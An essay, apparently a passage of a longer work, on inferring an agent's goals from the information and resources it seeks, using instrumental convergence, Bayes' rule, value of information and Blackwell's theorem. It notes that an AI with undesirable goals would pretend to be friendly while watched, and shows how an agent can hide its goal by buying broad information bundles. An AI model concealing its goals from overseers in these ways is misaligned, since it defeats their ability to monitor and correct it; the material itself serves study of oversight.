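# What an agent's search for information and resources reveals about its goals

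## Final goals, shared means and the weight of evidence

Goal inference means trying to work out what an agent wants by watching what it does. An agent here is anything that chooses actions for the outcomes it expects from them, such as a person, a company, or an AI system that plans and acts by itself. Psychologists study how people make these inferences, and computer scientists write programs that make them, which they call goal recognition. Much of what an observer sees is preparation, because an agent usually looks things up and gathers money, tools or materials before it gets what it wants, and this can take a long time.

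A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps achieve something else. Someone saving for a house wants the money instrumentally, and may want the house instrumentally too, as a way to live near their children. Preparation is the pursuit of instrumental goals, and agents with very different final goals may need the same preparation.

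### The convergence claim

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this point about machines. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include acquiring resources, self-protection and self-improvement. His running example is a robot that wants only to play and win chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said this robot would still try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of these helps with almost any goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) explicitly added information, which such systems would seek by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

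*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the claim its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such goal because, with mature technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, provided that doing so sacrificed nothing it cared about. Gathering information is another such goal because it improves decisions. Bostrom also argues that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, an observer cannot assume that a very capable agent wants something sensible.

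The claim is about most goals and broad categories of behaviour. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, counts a strategy as convergent if the best plans for at least 90% of reasonably simple goals would include it, an admittedly arbitrary threshold. "Acquire resources" plausibly meets it, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" probably doesn't, since some other method is likely to be better. Bostrom adds that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on the agent's final goals and its situation. For example, an agent that can get reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own.

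Researchers dispute how much the thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites Gallow and Thorstad, who find the existing arguments for convergent power-seeking inadequate. In his own formal analysis, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim, but its use is limited because an observer without substantive information about an agent's final goals cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. This makes it harder to predict behaviour from convergence alone, but it may help an observer infer goals, because where convergence leaves a choice open, the choice may depend on the final goal.

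Omohundro's chess robot wants computing power and money, as nearly any agent would, but it wants the money for chess books and tutors, which hardly any other agent would buy. Buying them is a goal-specific signature, meaning a feature of behaviour that is more likely under some final goals than under others.

### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Write *g*₁ and *g*₂ for two candidate goals and *e* for something the observer sees the agent do. Then

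$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid e)}{P(g_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid g_1)}{P(e \mid g_2)}$$

The left side is the odds between the two goals after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the behaviour is under the first goal than under the second.

Suppose an observer knows that a machine wants either to win at chess or to make paperclips, and the machine rents more computing power. If an agent with either goal would do so with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9, or 1, and the odds don't change. Observing a thousand such actions wouldn't change them either, because a thousand ratios of 1 multiply to 1. Suppose the machine then buys a book of chess openings. If the chess player would do this with probability 0.5 and the paperclip maker with probability 0.01,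 the ratio is 50, and the odds on chess rise fiftyfold.

A likelihood ratio always compares two particular hypotheses, so behaviour that is worthless as evidence on one question can be strong evidence on another. In an example from Arbital, a traveller finds a vast structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller can be confident that some intelligence built it for a purpose, since builders with all sorts of purposes would need to move matter and energy efficiently, and natural processes would hardly ever produce such a thing. But the structure doesn't help the traveller tell whether the builders were making cars or computers. Similarly, the fact that a machine rents computing power may help to show that it is pursuing some goal, but not which one.

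The same article warns against a related mistake, which is to take an instrumental goal for a final one. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, not because they have an independent urge to buy them. An observer who sees an agent accumulate money and concludes that it loves money makes the same mistake.

Failing to pursue a convergent goal can be more revealing than pursuing it. As an exception to resource-seeking, Arbital describes an agent with a bounded task and a built-in penalty for large effects on the world, which would acquire only the minimum it needed. If such an agent would turn down free resources with probability 0.9, and an agent with a more typical goal would do so with probability 0.1, then a refusal multiplies the odds that an agent has the bounded goal by nine.

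### Counting in bits

Multiplying ratios soon becomes awkward, so statisticians often add their logarithms instead. Good (1979), who was Alan Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II* that Turing scored evidence this way when breaking ciphers. Turing's unit was the ban, a factor of ten in the odds, named after the town of Banbury, where a printer produced the scoring sheets. Good thinks a tenth of a ban, the deciban, is about the smallest change in evidence that people can perceive directly by intuition. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which doubles the odds and equals about three decibans. Good writes in *Weight of Evidence* that "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence" equals the final log-odds.

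Good illustrates the idea with a die that may be fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, so each six gives one bit of evidence for loading. Any other throw has a likelihood ratio of 4/5, which is about a third of a bit against it.

A goal with a prior probability of one in a thousand starts with odds of 999 to 1 against it. Ten bits of evidence for the goal multiply the odds in its favor by 1,024, which makes them almost exactly even. Reaching 99% confidence takes between six and seven more bits. A goal with a prior of one in a million needs about twenty bits to reach even odds.

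| Evidence for a goal with a prior of 1 in 1,000 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (every goal makes the behaviour equally likely) | 0.1% |
| 1 bit | 0.2% |
| 5.6 bits (the chess book, with a ratio of 50) | about 5% |
| 10 bits | about 51% |
| 16.6 bits | about 99% |

The figure in the third row is low, even though a chess book seems telling, because few agents want to win at chess. If one agent in a thousand wants to win at chess and the rest make paperclips, the chess player has an even chance of buying the book, and each of the other 999 has a one in a hundred chance. Together, those 999 will buy about ten copies, so most of the buyers make paperclips.

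Turing proved that the expected weight of evidence in favour of the true hypothesis is never negative, and is zero only when each possible observation is equally likely under all the competing hypotheses. So an observer who knows the right probabilities can expect to gain evidence for the true hypothesis by watching an agent, unless the agent's goals make no difference to what it does. Turing also proved that the average likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis is exactly 1. With a fair die, one throw in six doubles the odds that the die is loaded and the other five multiply them by 4/5, so the average ratio is 1. Good explains that a false hypothesis usually loses support but occasionally gains a lot. Anyone who monitors many agents for a rare goal should therefore expect some striking false alarms.

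### When the bits add up

An observer may add up the bits from separate observations only if the observations are independent given the goal, meaning that once the goal is fixed, seeing one action doesn't change the probability of the next. This condition often fails. Suppose the machine buys a second chess book. If the observer counted it like the first, the total would be 11.3 bits. But perhaps the paperclip maker that bought one chess book was stocking a library, and so had a 0.7 chance of buying another, compared with 0.8 for the chess player. The second purchase then adds only about 0.2 bits, for a total of 5.8. The rule that always holds is to score each new observation by its likelihood ratio given everything already seen.

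Vague alternatives cause the same problem. According to Good, independence usually requires both hypotheses to be "simple", meaning that each fixes the probabilities of what the observer might see. The hypothesis "it wants to win at chess" might come close, but "it wants something else" covers booksellers, collectors and paperclip makers. Each chess book the agent buys makes those who would buy chess books anyway more likely relative to the others in that group.

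Under these conditions, Bayes' rule gives a workable model of how people infer goals. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe multiply the prior probability of each goal by the likelihood of every path an agent takes, treating the paths as independent given the goal and the surroundings. The agent in their model prefers better actions but does not always choose the best one. They showed sixteen people animations of a mouse running to a piece of cheese in a simple maze. In one condition, the mouse ran roughly straight to the cheese from each of four starting points. In the other, it first went to an unmarked spot in the middle. The first run was the same in both conditions, and afterwards both groups expected a direct route next time. Those who then saw the detours grew more confident with each run that the mouse would pass through the spot again. Every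 run in both conditions was consistent with both possible goals, reaching the cheese or visiting the spot on the way to it, since even the direct paths crossed the spot. People changed their minds because of how probable the later runs were under each goal.

### Setting the shared part aside

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, put a number on what is left once an observer discounts the behaviour that different goals have in common. They average an agent's behaviour over all its possible goals to get a "habit", a fictitious policy for an agent that does not know its goal. Then they measure how far the agent's actual behaviour, given its goal, departs from that habit:

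$$I(A;G \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{\pi_g(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\right]$$

Here π_g(*a* | *s*) is the probability of action *a* in situation *s* under goal *g*, and π₀ is the habit. The result is the average number of bits that an action carries about the goal. This is an upper limit on what an observer can learn on average, since a given observer may lack the skill or computing power to decode all of it. If the result is zero, nobody can guess the goal from the actions better than chance. The total across all actions is also limited by the number of possible goals. With a thousand equally likely goals, even a complete record of the agent's behaviour can yield no more than about ten bits on average, which is the amount needed to identify one goal.

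An agent can also change how much its actions reveal about its goals. Strouse and colleagues trained agents in two simple games, with a bonus or a penalty for revealing their goals. A second agent, which had to infer the goal by watching the first, earned more reward when the first had learned to reveal its goal and less when it had learned to hide it.

Researchers in goal recognition have a cruder measure that counts steps. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines "worst-case distinctiveness" as the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) gives the equivalent for a pair of goals, which is the longest opening sequence of steps that plans for both can share. A designer who wants agents to reveal their goals early can change the environment to shorten that sequence.

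In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) give an example in which an agent is stacking lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. The observer sees it take E off A and put E on D. Both RED and BED need E on D. The program counts landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for a goal must meet at some point. By then the agent has met 6 of 10 for RED, 5 of 10 for BED and 5 of 11 for SAD, so RED leads narrowly. Some landmarks deserve more weight than others. *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018) weights each one by the inverse of the number of candidate goals that need it, so a landmark unique to one goal counts fully and one common to three counts a third. Bayes' rule is stricter and gives no weight to a step that is equally likely under all three goals.

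The same question applies to an agent's search for information and resources. Once an observer discounts what nearly any agent would look up or stockpile, how many bits of evidence about this agent's goals remain in its choice of facts and resources, and in how it tries to get them?

### Three targets of inference

An observer studying a human being is usually trying to infer that person's own goal. With an AI system working for somebody, there are three different things to infer, and evidence about one may not be evidence about another.

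Suppose an AI agent's trace, the record of its outward actions, shows it comparing step-free hotels in Lisbon. The first target of inference is the assigned task, what a user or operator has told the agent to do. The searches are good evidence of that task, which is presumably to book a trip. The second target is facts about the user, such as whether someone in the party may use a wheelchair. What the user wants can differ from what the user asked for, so an observer who reconstructed the instructions perfectly could still be wrong about the user. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) studies cases in which a person's beliefs about a robot shape the goals they specify to it, so that those goals fall short of the person's true goals. Its remedy is to show a language model the plan the person expects the robot to follow and let the model ask questions.

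The third target is any final goal of the AI's own, and the hotel searches provide almost no evidence about it. Arbital lists pretending to be friendly among the things an AI with undesirable goals would have reason to do by default. If so, carrying out the assigned task is a convergent instrumental goal, at least while someone is watching. An AI that cares only about its user and one that wants something else would both compare step-free hotels, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. Any evidence would have to come from behaviour the task doesn't determine, such as making an enquiry or acquiring a resource that the task did not require.

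Even there, behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites an argument by Rajcic and Søgaard that behavioural measures of goal-directedness work less well when goals are coarse or underspecified. It also cites proofs that goal inference becomes less reliable when an agent's internal picture of the world is inaccurate. An AI might make a search its task doesn't call for because it has a goal of its own, or because it has misunderstood the task.

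## Information that every goal wants and information that only some goals want

A fact is useful to an agent only if learning it could change what the agent does. The price of wire might change where a paperclip maker buys its materials, but it won't change a chess robot's moves. Decision theorists measure this usefulness as the value of information, which is how much an agent's expected utility rises if it can learn something before it acts. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) credits Ronald Howard with first defining it in 1966.

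Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets out the calculation. Suppose an agent with goal *g* gets utility *u*<sub>g</sub>(*a*, θ) when it takes action *a* and the world is in state θ. It can act at once, or wait for a signal *s* and then act. The value of the signal is

$$V_g = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u_g(a,\theta) \mid s]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u_g(a,\theta)]$$

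The first term is the agent's expected utility if it picks the best action for each signal it might receive. The second is its expected utility if it picks the one action that looks best beforehand. Both terms depend on the agent's goal through *u*<sub>g</sub>. Two agents with the same beliefs and available actions can therefore value a report differently only if they have different goals.

### The miner and the farmer

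A plot of land may hold ore and may flood, independently and each with probability 0.5. A miner who digs gains 10 if there is ore and loses 6 if there isn't. Without more information the miner will dig, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2. With a reliable ore survey the miner will dig only if there is ore, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the survey is worth 5 − 2 = 3.

A farmer gains 6 by planting if there is no flood and loses 4 if there is. If a flood is as likely as not, the farmer can expect 1 from planting without a forecast and 3 with a reliable flood record, so the record is worth 2. The ore survey is worth nothing to the farmer, who would plant regardless of what it showed, and the flood record is worth nothing to the miner. A dossier containing both reports is worth only as much to each of them as the one report they can use.

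| Value to | Ore survey | Flood record | Dossier with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Farmer | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Even a report on the right subject is worthless if it isn't accurate enough. The miner should dig whenever the chance of ore is above 37.5%. If a survey is right only 60% of the time, a bad result lowers the chance of ore to 40%, so the miner still digs. The survey has value once its accuracy passes 62.5%, and at 75% it is worth 1. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that, in general, information has positive value exactly when it might make an action that was best beforehand no longer the best choice.

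An observer can sometimes tell that a fact has no value to an agent without knowing any probabilities or utilities. Everitt and colleagues draw a decision as a diagram that includes the agent's utility and uses arrows to show what affects what. Roughly, a fact can have value only if it still bears on the utility that the decision can affect, given everything else the agent will know when it decides. They prove that no other test based on the diagram alone can rule out more facts. In their example, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades, and in the imagined population grades depend on the applicant's school but not on gender. A system that wants only accurate predictions has a reason to look at an applicant's school but not their gender. If it went out of its way to find out the gender, that would be evidence that it also wanted something else.

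### Good's theorem

In 1967 Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. Write *P*(*e*<sub>k</sub>) for the probability of each answer the agent might get, and *EU*(*a* | *e*<sub>k</sub>) for the expected utility of an action given that answer. Then

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e_k) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a \mid e_k)$$

The left side is the expected utility of looking first, and the right side is the expected utility of acting now. An agent that looks first can choose a different action for each possible answer, or take the one action it would have taken without looking, so it can't expect to do worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back well before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in an unpublished note, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a version in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved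 it independently in 1954.

The proof works for any utility function, so it is a rigorous form of Bostrom's observation that information helps with most goals. (Tarsney goes further and treats information as a form of power.) Accepting free information is therefore very weak evidence of any particular goal, as is other convergent behaviour.

The theorem depends on several assumptions, which *Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow) examines one by one. The information must be free in every respect, including time and lost opportunities. The act of looking must not affect anything that the success of the agent's later choice depends on. The agent must maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It must also be certain to learn exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive answers.

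Ahmed and Salow challenge the last of these with an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance places the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so an even number looks twice as likely as an odd one, even though 53 is odd. The reverse happens when the true number is even. Suppose a bet on odd and a bet on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1 if they win. Anyone who looks first will buy the losing bet, so it is better not to look. Critics can reply that this misdescribes what people learn from a glance, and Ahmed and Salow argue only that the theorem is less obvious than it seems.

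Their other counterexample concerns attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. Ahmed and Salow show that someone with both should turn down a free hint about the draw in at least one of the two choices, because the only effect the hint could have is to make them willing to take the option they now reject.

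*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives an everyday exception. A reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and could first read a summary of the novel's plot that names the villain. The summary is free, but it would spoil the novel, so a reader who likes suspense will refuse it. The refusal is good evidence of what the reader wants, as it is when an agent turns down free resources.

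### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

Good's theorem compares a report with no report. An observer is more likely to see an agent choose between sources, and the main result for that case comes from the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines an experiment as a list of probability distributions over what might be observed, one for each state of the world. An ore survey, a web search and a chat with a neighbour are all experiments in this sense. A survey that is right 75% of the time gives a positive result with probability 0.75 if there is ore and 0.25 if there isn't.

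One experiment is a garbling of another if somebody could produce its results by randomly scrambling the other's results, without knowing the true state. If a clerk copies a perfect ore survey but writes the wrong answer in a randomly chosen quarter of cases, the copy is a garbling of the original. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes this as a product of matrices. The matrices *P* and *Q* hold the probabilities of each result in each state for two experiments, and *Q* is a garbling of *P* if *PM* = *Q* for some matrix *M* of scrambling probabilities.

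Blackwell's theorem states that every agent, whatever its goal and prior beliefs, values one experiment at least as highly as another if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. This ranking is called the Blackwell order. The "if" half is easy to prove. Anyone who has the original survey can scramble it as the clerk did and then act as they would have acted on the copy, so the original can't be worth less.

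The other half matters more for inferring goals. This half is the claim that when the second experiment is not a garbling of the first, some goal favours the second. Liang proves it by comparing the ways each experiment lets an agent make its actions depend on the state. In that case, the second experiment allows at least one pattern of behaviour that the first does not. A standard result in geometry then supplies a utility function for which that pattern beats anything the first experiment allows. Blackwell had proved this half for two states by 1951. Sherman and Stein extended it to any experiment with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953).

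Suppose an agent chooses between two experiments at the same price, one of which is a garbling of the other. Whatever its goal, it should be at least as likely to choose the more informative one. The probability of that choice is therefore between 0.5 and 1 under every goal, so observing it can favour one goal over another by at most 2 to 1, or one bit. Reaching that limit requires the agent to be indifferent between the experiments under one of the goals. If every candidate goal gives the agent a clear use for the information, the choice provides almost no evidence about which goal it has. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) makes a similar point about larger sets of choices. If each choice shows only that the agent liked the chosen experiment at least as much as the other, then any record of choices is consistent with an agent that doesn't care about information.

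An agent's gain from the better experiment still depends on its goal. Liang compares one reading from an instrument that is right 75% of the time with two independent readings. The single reading is a garbling of the pair, since anyone with two readings can ignore one. But the second reading is worth nothing to a gambler who wins 1 by guessing which of two equally likely states is true. If it agrees with the first, the gambler's guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the odds return to even and either guess is equally good. For the miner, the second reading is worth 0.375. When both readings are bad, the chance of ore is 10% and the miner stays at home, but when they disagree, the chance is 50% and digging is worthwhile.

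### Experiments that Blackwell's order leaves unranked

In most pairs of experiments, neither is better for every goal. Scrambling the results of an ore survey can't turn them into a flood record, or the reverse, so by Blackwell's theorem some goals, such as the miner's, favour the survey and others, such as the farmer's, favour the flood record.

Two tests of the same fact can also be unranked. Suppose one ore test always detects ore but also gives a positive result on half of the barren plots. A second test never gives a false alarm but misses half of the ore. The first test is worth 1.5 to the miner and the second only 0.5, because the miner would dig by default and mainly needs to know which plots to avoid. A second miner faces a riskier dig, with a gain of 6 if there is ore and a loss of 10 if there isn't. This miner would stay at home by default and needs a reason to dig, so the first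 test is worth only 0.5 and the second 1.5. Both miners want to know about ore, but an observer can tell them apart by which kind of error each most wants a test to prevent.

The same thing happens in medicine. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compares what people learn from different AI systems. A doctor intervenes when the probability of disease passes some threshold, and changing that threshold can change which system is more useful. The paper concludes that "there is no context-free ranking" if neither system is better in Blackwell's sense.

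### How much a choice reveals

To turn these values into likelihood ratios, an observer needs to know how reliably agents choose what is best for them. A common assumption is that the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(\text{option } i \mid g) = \frac{e^{\beta V_g(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta V_g(j)}}$$

Here β measures how precise the agent's choices are. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) explains that an agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and that as β grows without limit the agent always takes the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) justifies the formula as the one that assumes least about an agent beyond how well it does on average. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions rival models, popular in marketing research, in which people always take the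 best option but their utilities fluctuate at random. The bits calculated below would differ somewhat under such a model.

If β = 1 and the ore survey and the flood record have the same price, the miner chooses the survey with probability *e*³/(*e*³ + 1), or 0.95. The farmer chooses it with probability 1/(1 + *e*²), or 0.12. Choosing the survey therefore favours "miner" by about 8 to 1, which is 3 bits. Choosing the flood record favours "farmer" by about 19 to 1, because the miner loses more than the farmer does by choosing the wrong report, and so chooses it less often.

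If the agent is offered a choice between the dossier, free, and nothing, the miner takes the dossier with probability 0.95 and the farmer with probability 0.88. Taking it therefore favours "miner" by about 1.08 to 1, or 0.11 bits. An observer would have to see 27 such choices in a row, all independent given the goal, to get as much evidence as from one choice of the survey over the flood record. Taking the dossier is better evidence that the agent has some interest in the land. Someone with no interest would take it half the time, so taking it favours "miner" over "no interest" by 1.9 to 1.

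The next table shows how the evidence for "miner" changes with the precision of the agent's choices. In the last column, the dossier costs 2.5, more than it is worth to the farmer but less than to the miner.

| β | Survey chosen over flood record | Free dossier chosen over nothing | Dossier bought for 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.6 bits | 0.16 bits | 0.36 bits |
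| 1 | 3.0 bits | 0.11 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 2 | 5.8 bits | 0.02 bits | 1.4 bits |

As an agent chooses more precisely, its choice between the two reports reveals more about its goal, because a farmer hardly ever takes the survey by mistake. Taking the free dossier eventually reveals less, because the little evidence it gives comes from careless farmers leaving it behind slightly more often than miners do, and careful farmers don't. Taking it gives at most about 0.16 bits at any level of noise.

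An observer who gets β wrong will misjudge the evidence. If the agent's true β is 0.5 but the observer assumes 2, then on seeing the agent choose the survey, the observer will multiply the odds on "miner" by 55 instead of 3. Ghosal and colleagues studied such errors in simulated navigation tasks, where they inferred what a person wanted from demonstrations, comparisons and decisions to stop a robot. Assuming too high a β did more damage than assuming too low a β, because it led the observer to treat mistakes as deliberate. They addressed this by first estimating β, asking people to pursue goals that the observer already knew. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β can't be identified without a known goal. The formula contains only the product of β and the value, so a careful agent with little at stake can behave just like a careless one with a lot at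 stake.

### The price of breadth

Suppose the dossier and the two single reports are now on one menu instead of separate ones, all at the same price, and the agent must take one. With β still at 1, the miner likes the survey and the dossier equally and takes each 49% of the time. The farmer takes the dossier 47% of the time. Nearly half of either agent's choices are therefore for the dossier, and each of those favours "miner" by only 1.04 to 1.

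If the miner and the farmer are equally likely to begin with, one choice between the two single reports gives an average of 0.60 bits of information about the agent's goal, out of a possible 1. Offering the dossier as well, at the same price, cuts the average to 0.31 bits, because the agent can then get both reports without showing which one it wanted.

Charging more for the dossier restores evidence about the agent's goal. If the dossier costs 1 more than a single report, the average evidence rises to 0.44 bits, and if it costs 3 more, to 0.57. This happens because agents stop paying for information they can't use and buy only the report they need. Choosing the dossier remains weak evidence, favouring "miner" by at most 1.08 to 1 however large the surcharge.

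For perfectly precise agents, a tiny difference in price can change how much a choice reveals. Ghosal and colleagues point out that when several options tie for best, choosing one is weaker evidence, because the agent could as easily have chosen another. At equal prices the miner is tied between the survey and the dossier, and picks each half the time. Picking the survey reveals the miner's goal, but picking the dossier reveals nothing. The smallest surcharge on the dossier breaks the tie, and then every choice reveals the goal. But a miner who sees even a slight chance of taking up farming will always take the dossier when it costs no more than the survey, and so will a farmer who might one day mine. An observer then can't tell the two apart by their choices.

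The loss grows with the number of possible goals. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely goals, each with its own report, and agents choose precisely. An agent that gets one report reveals its goal completely, which is about ten bits of information, while one that copies the whole archive with the same effort reveals nothing about its goal. In practice, copying an archive often takes as little effort as reading one page of it, but an agent typing a search query still has to name its subject.

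An agent can also hide its goal by buying broad information when it costs little more than the information it needs. An agent that would lose 2 if an observer worked out its goal should be willing to pay up to 2 extra for the dossier, and if the dossier costs no more, the agent can hide its goal at no extra cost. Its enquiries are then no longer free in Good's sense, because looking itself has consequences.

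The price difference between the single reports also matters. If the survey costs 2 more than the flood record and the agent buys it anyway, the odds that the agent is a miner rise by a factor of about 41, or 5.3 bits, because a farmer would hardly ever pay extra for the wrong report. If the survey is 2 cheaper, the factor is only about 2, because half of all farmers would buy it to save money.

An observer who can set the prices should therefore sell reports separately, charge extra for bundles, and look for prices that one candidate would pay and another wouldn't. For the dossier alone, any price between 2 and 3 works. At a price of 5, a purchase would be stronger evidence, favouring "miner" by 2.5 to 1, but even the miner would buy only 12% of the time. Testing one pair of candidate goals in this way is a much smaller task than recovering an agent's whole utility function from its choices.

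## What choices of information reveal about a goal, and what they cannot

In *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, Whitmeyer (2024) asks how much of an agent's utility function an observer could recover from the agent's choices of information alone. In the model, the observer learns how the agent ranks various experiments but never sees what it does with the results. The observer knows which states of the world are possible and how likely the agent thinks each one is, but doesn't know the agent's utility function or even what its actions are. The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, and only finitely many of its actions are ever the best choice.

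### Finding the borders

For each belief the agent might hold, there is a highest expected utility it can get by acting on that belief. Whitmeyer calls this the value function. If *x* is a belief, then

$$V(x) = \max_a \mathbb{E}_x[u(a,\theta)]$$

The miner's belief is the probability *p* that the plot holds ore. Digging is worth 10*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 16*p* − 6, and staying at home is worth 0. The value function is therefore flat until *p* reaches the miner's threshold of 0.375, then rises in a straight line. All value functions of this kind consist of linear pieces joined at kinks, with one piece for each action that is uniquely best at some belief. Each piece covers a region of beliefs in which the agent takes the same action.

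An experiment replaces the agent's prior belief with a spread of possible beliefs that average out to the prior. The experiment's value is the average of the value function over that spread, minus the value function at the prior. The two differ exactly when the spread crosses a kink in the value function, where the agent would change its action. So if the agent is indifferent between a report and a more detailed version of it, there is no kink among the beliefs that the extra detail separates. If the agent strictly prefers the more detailed version, there is one.

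Three comparisons are enough to find the miner's border exactly.

| Report | More detailed version | Miner's ranking | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Proves there is ore, or lowers its chance to 37.5% | Indifferent | No border between 37.5% and 100% |
| Proves there is ore, or lowers its chance to 25% | Splits the 25% result into 0% and 37.5% | Indifferent | No border between 0% and 37.5% |
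| Proves there is ore, or lowers its chance to 37.5% | Splits the 37.5% result into 25% and 50% | Prefers more detail | A border between 25% and 50% |

The only place left for a border is 37.5% itself.

Whitmeyer proves that the method works for any finite number of states and undominated actions, which are the actions that are uniquely best for some belief. It requires one indifference for each region and one strict preference for each pair of neighbouring regions. An observer can therefore learn from finitely many rankings how many distinct undominated actions the agent has and which beliefs make each one best. The observer can't learn from these rankings what the actions are or whether the agent has several equivalent ways of doing one of them.

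The theorem guarantees that a suitable list of comparisons exists, but an observer who doesn't already know the borders has to search for them. Indifference is also hard to see, because an indifferent agent still has to pick something. Charging a little for information helps. If a report that either proves there is ore or lowers its chance to some figure costs 0.1, the miner will buy it only if that figure is below about 36.7%. Smaller charges move this cutoff closer to 37.5% but leave less at stake, so a slightly careless agent will choose almost at random and the observer will need many more choices.

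### Finding the stakes

An agent's rankings of reports can't reveal how much it stands to gain or lose. A miner who would gain 100 or lose 60 has the same border as one who would gain 10 or lose 6, and ranks every pair of reports the same way. Whitmeyer proves that collecting more rankings never reveals these amounts, because multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged.

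Knowing how much more utility the agent gets from one experiment than from another does help. Whitmeyer proves that finitely many of these differences, added to the rankings, identify the agent's utility function up to a payoff that doesn't depend on its action. One difference for each pair of neighbouring regions is enough.

The miner has only two regions, so the observer needs only one number. Suppose the extra detail in the last row of the table is worth 0.8 to the miner. That detail splits a result that comes up 80% of the time, and half of those times the miner ends up at 50%, which is 0.125 above the border. If the value function rises with slope *m* beyond the border, the detail is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.125 × *m*, so *m* must be 16. Digging is therefore worth 16(*p* − 0.375) more than staying at home, which is 10 more if there is ore and 6 less if there isn't. The observer has recovered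 the miner's payoffs without seeing it dig. Utility has no natural unit, but if the agent values each extra unit of money equally, the observer can measure the value of each report by the most the agent would pay for it.

### When the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs

An observer who doesn't know the agent's prior can't tell what the agent would believe after a report, but can still tell how strongly each possible result favours one state over another. From the rankings, the observer can then work out how strong the evidence must be before the agent changes its action. The miner, for example, gives up digging when a report favours barren ground by more than 5 to 3. Whitmeyer shows that an observer who also has the utility differences can work out what every experiment is worth to the agent, whatever its prior.

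These choices still don't separate the prior from the payoffs. A more pessimistic miner might think the chance of ore is only 25%, but stand to gain 20 by finding it and lose only 4 by digging in vain. This miner also gives up at 5 to 3, and values every ore report as the first miner does. A perfect survey, for example, is worth 3 to both. An observer can predict which reports either miner will buy without knowing which one it is, but needs other evidence to distinguish what the miner wants from what the miner believes.

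### The doctor and the poisoner

An invented case illustrates how much the limit from relabelling can hide. A patient is allergic to either drug A or drug B, each with probability 0.5. A doctor wants to give the patient the safe drug, and a poisoner wants to give the harmful one. Each gets a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Without a test, each succeeds half the time. With a test that is right with probability *q*, each succeeds with probability *q*, so the test is worth *q* − 0.5 to both.

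The doctor and the poisoner also agree about tests that detect one allergy better than the other. If *p* is the chance that the patient is allergic to A, both have the value function max(*p*, 1 − *p*). Given the same result, the doctor avoids the drug that the poisoner picks, but swapping the labels on the drugs turns one problem into the other. The two are therefore equally likely to choose any given test, and even a complete record of their tests would provide no evidence about which is which.

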